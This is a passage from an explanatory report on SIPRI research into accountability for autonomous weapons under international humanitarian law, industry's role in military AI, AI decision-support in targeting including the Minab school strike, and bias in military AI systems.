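Courts would also have to decide what a user ought to have known. Bo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect everyone to know everything, and accept that users may assume that developers and testers did their jobs in good faith. A legal review can inform the weapon's manual, and a commander who ignored the manual's limits would find it harder to plead ignorance.

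The authors identify three further gaps or uncertainties in the criminal law:

- **Indiscriminate attacks.** International law has no agreed definition of a specific war crime of indiscriminate attack. Additional Protocol I does list a crime under that name, but it applies only when the attacker knows that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. Courts and scholars have had to work out when an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective is criminal.
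- **Precautions.** Failing to take precautions breaches IHL but is not itself a war crime. A prosecutor can only use the failure as evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians.
- **Omissions.** Suppose the drone had sent back video, and the operator saw the bus and did not press the abort button. Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to attacking the bus. Delegates negotiating the Rome Statute considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one.

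The rule on precautions, which fits the bus case best when the state is accused, is therefore of little use against an individual.

### Commanders and developers

Command responsibility seems to offer a way around the problem of intent. Under this doctrine, military commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes, or were about to, and failed to prevent the crimes or punish the subordinates. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. Some scholars would even call a commander negligent for failing to install an available software update that made the weapon more accurate.

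But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A few scholars liken the drone to a subordinate. Others reply that a crime requires a guilty mind, which a machine does not have, and the GGE warns in its principles against treating these weapons as if they were human. If these critics are right, the doctrine covers a commander who ignored an operator's plan to attack buses, but not one whose operator made an honest mistake, which is the case that worries people most about autonomous weapons.

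The commander must also have had effective control over whoever committed the crime. Those who would extend the doctrine to machines suggest that this requires real-time monitoring and the ability to abort the mission, and the drone in this case allows neither.

The most suitable charge for developers is aiding and abetting. It requires that somebody committed a war crime and that the developer's work contributed substantially to it. The developer must also have known that there was an armed conflict and that the work would assist the crime. The Rome Statute adds that the developer must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who rewrites the target profile during the war for a unit that openly wants to hit buses, and who wants the attacks to succeed, could be a participant. Training the software badly three years before the war would almost certainly not make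 an engineer a participant. When dozens of programmers and data labellers are involved, it may also be impossible to establish whose work caused the error.

### Finding out what happened

Proving any of this requires an investigation. States must investigate suspected war crimes, but IHL does not prescribe how, and states rarely publish details of their methods. Critics have faulted existing internal inquiries for poor records, favouring military sources over civilian ones, and too readily calling incidents regrettable accidents.

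Autonomous weapons could make this worse. An investigator can see the inputs and outputs of machine-learned software, but not necessarily why it classified a bus as a troop carrier. Several groups may also share responsibility. Perhaps the company mislabelled some training images, the reviewers never tested the drone at dusk, and the planners used week-old traffic data. A criminal inquiry looking for one guilty person could then fail to find one. Bo and colleagues therefore want more routine administrative investigations, which can identify failures across an organisation, and more safety investigations, which examine technical faults.

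The same weapons could also leave better evidence than a rifle does. A digital log might preserve the sensor image, the software's confidence score, the search area and the name of the person who approved it. Britain told the GGE in 2018 that automatic recording might improve accountability, and the United States has made a similar argument. But if only the army that launched the weapon can read the logs, outside investigators will be no better off than they are now.

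Bo and colleagues recommend that states agree on what IHL requires of each person involved, and set out who must do what, when and where. They also recommend that states exchange information on how they review weapons, train soldiers and investigate incidents, and identify technical features that would make a weapon unlawful or impossible to investigate. They conclude that a state should not develop or use an AWS that would prevent it from investigating effectively.

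In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, a post that Bruun did not co-write, Boulanin and Bo (2023) went further and suggested that a ban could cover unexplainable machine-learning algorithms. They also consider current machine-learning techniques for target recognition unexplainable, so such a ban would exclude much of what militaries want to buy. It may also require more than a court needs. To judge the commander, a court mainly has to know the test results, whether the commander had seen them, and what search area the commander approved. Good records could show all this even if nobody can explain why the software misread an image.

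### Is there a gap that the law cannot fill?

The 2022 report treats responsibility as something states can secure largely by clarifying existing law. Some scholars think the problem is deeper. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who deployed it, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for deaths in war.

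Bo and colleagues concede that criminal law cannot hold a person responsible for effects that nobody could foresee, and clearer standards would not change that. But the same is true of older weapons. A gunner who shells a bus after a reasonable mistake has not committed a war crime either. Autonomous weapons create a distinctive problem if such cases become much more common, or if armies can choose opaque systems and then claim that nobody could have known what they would do. The report's proposals on testing, records and assigned duties are better suited to preventing that excuse than to keeping such cases rare.

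The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who took part in SIPRI's workshop and commented on the report, has proposed a different remedy. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that these weapons could commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be liable for those violations much as a company can be liable for a dangerous product. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict.

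Under the later proposal, the families in the bus case would not have to show that the strike was more than an accident. This is its great advantage over existing law, under which a state owes reparation for a breach but not for an accident. The proposal would not punish anyone, so it would not satisfy people who want someone held to blame. It would also require states to accept a new and potentially expensive liability, whereas Bo and colleagues ask them mainly to explain how they understand their existing obligations. Even that is a lot to ask, given how little the GGE could agree on in 2026.

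### What states can expect of companies

The 2022 report left corporate responsibility for separate work. The ICC can try only natural persons, so it could prosecute an employee of the company that trained the drone's software but not the company itself. Bruun returned to the subject of industry in 2026, as more governments argued that military AI should be "lawful by design".

In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) agree that design matters. A supplier may choose the training data, the tests, and the threshold at which software classifies something as a target. Lowering that threshold would make the drone miss fewer troop carriers but strike more buses. They worry that governments may trust suppliers to deliver legal compliance along with the product.

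Their first, practical objection is that companies do not appear to invest in IHL expertise. They found few references to IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. This evidence is thin, since a company can employ specialists without advertising them, but a small start-up may well have none. They also argue that no design can guarantee compliance, because a soldier can use a well-designed system somewhere it was not built for. And IHL applies primarily to states, so a government cannot meet its obligations by accepting a supplier's assurances. It needs to check them itself, through measures such as independent tests, legal reviews and contracts that require the supplier to disclose relevant information.

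Bruun and Goussac leave open what companies themselves should have to do. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) offers them a voluntary guideline. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, also for UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) calls a shared framework vital for states because companies make the design choices long before deployment. A SIPRI project, for which Bruun is the contact, will recommend how states can turn their legal commitments into standards and guidance for industry. As part of that project, SIPRI held a closed meeting of officials, companies, academics and international organisations on 9 and 10 September 2026 (SIPRI, 2026).

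In SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), Bruun and Bo point out that many AI products will need monitoring and updates from the supplier during use, and that armies without enough technical knowledge may rely on the supplier's advice. This weakens one obstacle to prosecuting developers, because an engineer who adjusts a targeting system in wartime is much closer to the attack than one who finished work years before. The other obstacles remain, especially proving knowledge and purpose.

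It also exposes companies to attack. Earlier in 2026, Iran struck Amazon cloud data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that provided many civilian services. Under the ordinary test for a military objective, a data centre does not become a lawful target merely because its owner has military customers. Even if it met that test, the attacker would have to weigh the harm to civilians who depend on it.

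The companies are meanwhile helping to shape the rules. States have invited them into UN discussions on military AI and into the REAIM process, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI that began in 2023. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Bruun see clear advantages in this but warn that it can lead to regulatory capture, meaning undue industry influence over policies and standards. States insist that they alone make the decisions, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement if officials lack the knowledge to set the terms of industry's involvement.

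A ministry that cannot check a supplier's claims about its software will also struggle to judge that supplier's advice on regulating it. Governments have little time to build that expertise before talks on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, where states are due to discuss what policy they want. A General Assembly committee voted on 30 October 2026 to hold the talks.

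## AI decision support and bias in targeting

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations, such as possible targets, to people who then decide what to do. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, pointed out that lawyers had paid these systems comparatively little attention next to autonomous weapons. The same month, Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compared the two technologies and asked how much of the debate on autonomous weapons also applies to decision-support systems. Their comparison is conceptual and draws on published literature, earlier SIPRI research and conversations with selected experts, and they did not test any system.

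### Following a target through each kind of system

Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. An AWS works only in the third phase. Decision support can in principle be used in all four, although using it to set high-level goals is still mostly an aspiration. The table compares the radar-hunting drone with a hypothetical system that helps an intelligence unit find the people who run a militia's supply line.

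| | Radar-hunting drone | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Data that go in | Signals its own sensors pick up in flight | Phone records, drone video, satellite images, informants' reports |
| What the machine produces | A match with its target profile, then an attack | A ranked list of people who behave like known suppliers |
| What people decide | The type of target, the area and the duration, all before launch | Whether each person is a lawful target, and whether and how to attack |
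| Who or what applies force | The drone, with no further human input | An aircrew or other unit, after someone approves the strike |

Such software may also flag a vehicle in hours of video or predict where enemy troops will move, without nominating targets. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats intelligence processing and target recommendation as separate uses with different problems. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a person they have already marked as a target reaches a given place.

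AWS and AI decision-support systems both change what people do in targeting, and the same IHL rules govern the attacks. In either, AI can fail when the data are poor or the surroundings unfamiliar, often in ways its users cannot see. Blanchard and Bruun find that the main difference is how a mistake leads to harm. An AWS that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier attacks it unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

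The legal question for someone launching an AWS is whether an assessment made beforehand will stay valid. Someone using decision-support software has to decide how far to rely on its recommended targets, and whether a probability can stand in for the judgement that IHL requires about a particular person or building. An AWS clearly needs a legal review under Article 36, but it is less clear whether decision-support software does. The ICRC argues that the software needs one if it forms part of a weapon platform or influences how people use weapons.

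The categories also overlap. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. A crew can move the system from one category to the other by changing a setting.

### When approval stops being judgement

A person who approves every strike may still exercise very little judgement. One reason is automation bias, which Ingvild Bode describes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) as trusting automated outputs more than one's own critical thinking. Another is that these tools are built to filter information, so an analyst who sees ten flagged clips cannot notice what was in the other nine hundred. Speed worsens both problems because units can carry out more attacks before anyone obtains better information.

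In the worst case Blanchard and Bruun describe, people use a decision-support system as a "de facto" autonomous weapon system, with an operator who passively approves whatever it recommends. Their main example is Habsora ("the Gospel"), which Israel has used in Gaza. Human operators formally authorise the strikes, but the system is reportedly designed for rapid cycles, with little to slow the step from recommendation to attack. This description relies on press accounts, since outsiders cannot inspect the system, and Blanchard and Bruun say only that such a system could tip towards automation without well-designed checks.

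The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 raised the same worry on a larger scale. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence data and helps staff choose targets and weapons. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the total reached 13,000 within a month. The first day's figure works out to about one target every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many teams work in parallel and may have prepared targets long before. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

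Blanchard and Bruun also note that the tools can show commanders more options and make decisions more consistent, and that some commentators expect better estimates of civilian harm, for example from software that maps critical infrastructure. An analyst who no longer has to watch all the video could spend the time thinking about whether to strike. That depends on whether commanders use the saved time to check targets or to pursue more of them.

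Suppose, for illustration, that analysts working by hand propose ten targets a day, one of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors. Reviewers then approve one wrong strike every five days, or about 2 per cent of all approved strikes. Now suppose a new tool halves the error rate to 5 per cent but proposes a hundred targets a day.

- If reviewers still catch 80 per cent of the errors, only about 1 per cent of approved strikes are wrong, yet one wrong strike gets through every day.
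- If hurried reviewers who trust the tool catch 40 per cent, three wrong strikes get through every day, or about 3 per cent of those approved.

In the first case, the tool has made each strike safer but the campaign as a whole more dangerous. Distinction and proportionality apply to each attack separately, so a lawyer applying them would look mainly at the percentages. The duty of constant care covers whole operations, so it seems better suited to assessing the daily total.

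A casualty estimate from a decision support system can also distract commanders from earlier duties. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, an article on proportionality and decision support, argues that armed forces must fully meet the duties of constant care and precaution before and during any proportionality assessment. A commander who reads that a strike will probably kill four civilians still has to ask whether the target has been correctly identified, and whether using a smaller weapon or striking later would spare them.

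### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Air Force Times reported that members of Congress soon asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

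The published accounts, most of them based on unnamed officials, agree that the intelligence was out of date. They differ over the part that AI played:

- Sources told Semafor, for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the fault lay with people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
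- Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting platform contained the alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.
- The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators found a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
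- Bloomberg, whose findings Erfan summarises, cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They listed over-reliance on AI as one contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, goes further than that.

Outlook India reported in September 2026, in "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Lawmakers publicly demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, O'Connor reported.

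If CNN's sources are right, the platform displayed a correct warning and people overrode it, so the problem was not simply that people trusted a machine too much. Software that automatically compared old and new images might have saved the school if someone had had time to act on the result. In every version of events, people had the legal duty to verify the target. In March, after the first reports that the targeting data were old, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions.

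### Whether to regulate the two together

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states. The first is to add decision support to the talks on AWS, where delegates could draw on a decade of argument about human control. But the GGE has mostly avoided singling out particular technologies, so it might neglect problems specific to AI, such as the mass collection of data. It would also have to choose between covering a narrow set of targeting tools and covering everything superficially. The second option is a separate process, which could cover surveillance and human rights law. It would take time and require new expertise, though, and might produce rules that contradict those on AWS. The third option is to take no specific approach, which is flexible but would probably produce only general principles.

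They conclude that the similarities and differences could justify any of the three, and that the choice will depend on political appetite. They don't choose one themselves. They recommend only that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, apply what they have learned from the AWS debate, and commission research on the remaining questions.

If the Patriot can change category at the turn of a switch, rules that depend on the category will be easy to avoid. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policy could instead look at how people and machines divide tasks over the course of an attack. A rule based on that division could require a minimum of independent checking before any strike proposed by software, whatever the system is called. The talks on military AI due in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 could take this up without reopening the GGE's hard-won characterization of autonomous weapons.

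### What counts as bias

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) distinguishes a neutral sense of bias, meaning any skew in how a system performs, from a value-laden sense that covers only unfair treatment of groups of people. A weapon programmed to attack one model of tank is biased towards that tank in the neutral sense, but this is unobjectionable. States had debated whether bias could be wanted or intended without settling which sense they meant. Blanchard and Bruun proposed a definition based on unfairness because that was what worried the states that raised the issue.

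In SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025), Bruun and Marta Bo define bias in military AI as a system being unintentionally inclined towards or against certain individuals or groups in a way that is systemic and unfair. "Systemic" means that the harm reflects inequalities in society and is more than a stray error. Because the definition covers only unintentional bias, it would exclude a case where an army deliberately programmed its software to treat every young man as a fighter, though doing so could still break the law.

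Germany's foreign ministry funded the project. According to SIPRI, Bruun and Bo drew on five interviews and a workshop for 15 experts in Stockholm in February 2025, whose participants included people from the ICRC, governments, Palantir and OpenAI. The participants discussed hypothetical cases. The best-documented examples in SIPRI's work are civilian, such as facial recognition that performs worse on darker skin. Bruun and Bo can therefore explain how bias could cause unlawful harm in war, but not how often it does.

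Bias can enter at three points. The first is society, whose inequalities end up in the data. Software trained on Western churches to recognise protected buildings may not recognise other places of worship. Even accurate records can mislead. If an army has watched one district far more closely than the others, it will have found more fighters there, and software trained on its records may keep singling out that district.

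Developers can add bias when they label data and when they choose proxies, which are indirect signs of something the system cannot measure. For example, raised arms may serve as a proxy for surrender. Workshop participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and training data also contain few examples of surrender.

Bias can also develop during use. A tool trained on data from the countryside may fail in a city, and a population changes as a war goes on. Bruun and Bo cite evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during conflict. A dataset that was representative at the start may therefore become unrepresentative.

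### From a phone card to a strike

In *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status. An army fighting a group that wears no uniforms might have files on hundreds of captured fighters, many of whom used prepaid cards, but almost no information on local migrant workers, who use them too. The developers might then choose the cards as an indicator, or the software might find the correlation by itself.

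A migrant labourer who uses a prepaid phone and travels before dawn with a group of other men gets a high score, and the system adds him to a list of recommended targets. An analyst with forty more names to check sees that his phone, hours and travelling companions all fit the pattern, and approves him as a target. The mistake arose because the system's data included no examples of innocent people with such phones, not because anyone involved was prejudiced against migrant workers. If an autonomous weapon system applied an equally skewed profile, there would not be even the analyst's brief check.

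Bias can also cause a system to overlook civilians. Software that counts civilians near a target may miss wheelchair users if its training images contain few wheelchairs. A system that infers civilian presence from phone activity may register a poor neighbourhood as nearly empty.

### What the law requires in response

The labourer's case raises the question of how specific a target profile has to be under the rule of distinction. Some experts think broad profiles are hard to reconcile with a duty to assess each person in context, while others say IHL leaves armies wide discretion. Bruun and Bo rule out criteria that are unreasonable and lead to foreseeable, systematic errors.

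The rules on precautions apply more clearly. Bruun and Bo argue that a user who acts on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further breaches the duty to verify targets. Nobody has to prove intent, since a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough.

A commander who relies on a count that omits some civilians will underestimate the harm to civilians. Whether this breaks the proportionality rule depends on whether somebody should have foreseen the omission.

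Bruun and Bo rely most on the duty of constant care, because it applies before and between attacks. They argue that it obliges armed forces to consider the whole civilian population, including differences of age, sex, ethnicity and disability. The duty could then cover the choice of training data, which would make reducing bias a legal obligation rather than just good practice. They present this as an arguable reading, and the lawyers at SIPRI's 2022 workshop had already disagreed over how far such duties extend to developers.

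IHL also prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. The prohibition clearly protects prisoners and others in an army's power. Whether it applies to targeting is unsettled, and Bruun and Bo ask states to give their views.

### What armies can do about it

Most of the measures Bruun and Bo propose apply before a system reaches the battlefield. They say developers should use recent data from the place where the army will fight, and reviewers should test whether error rates differ between groups. Users should know what the training data contained and how the system performed in tests. They also want bias specialists in procurement, training for the people who review and operate the systems, and more varied development teams, with gender and cultural advisers who know the area.

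People using AI decision support need time and independent sources to check its output. Most of the experts consulted favoured keeping autonomous weapons that use AI out of populated areas and limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, because judgements about human behaviour are the most prone to bias.

These measures have drawbacks. Better data about a population means more surveillance of it, which threatens privacy. A company that builds a general-purpose model cannot know where an army will later use it, and may refuse to disclose its training data. Some officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system on those terms, but it is unclear how many governments would refuse in practice.

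People are biased too, so a fair test would compare the software with the people it assists or replaces. Bruun and Bo agree that bias is an old problem but argue that the speed, scale and opacity of AI make it worse. Ray Acheson, who directs Reaching Critical Will, made a similar point about their report in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), saying that AI amplifies human bias. A biased model affects every unit that uses it, not just the cases one analyst handles. However, engineers can test a model on thousands of cases and retrain it, which is much harder to do with an analyst, though this only helps if armies do the testing. Human review does not fully solve the problem either, since reviewers may share the software's assumptions, so Bruun and Bo want them to check other sources as well.

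They also accept that nobody can remove bias from AI entirely. The law requires only feasible steps against foreseeable harm, but what is foreseeable changes as people learn more. A developer might once have argued that nobody had thought about wheelchairs, but a government that has attended SIPRI's presentations will find that harder to argue.
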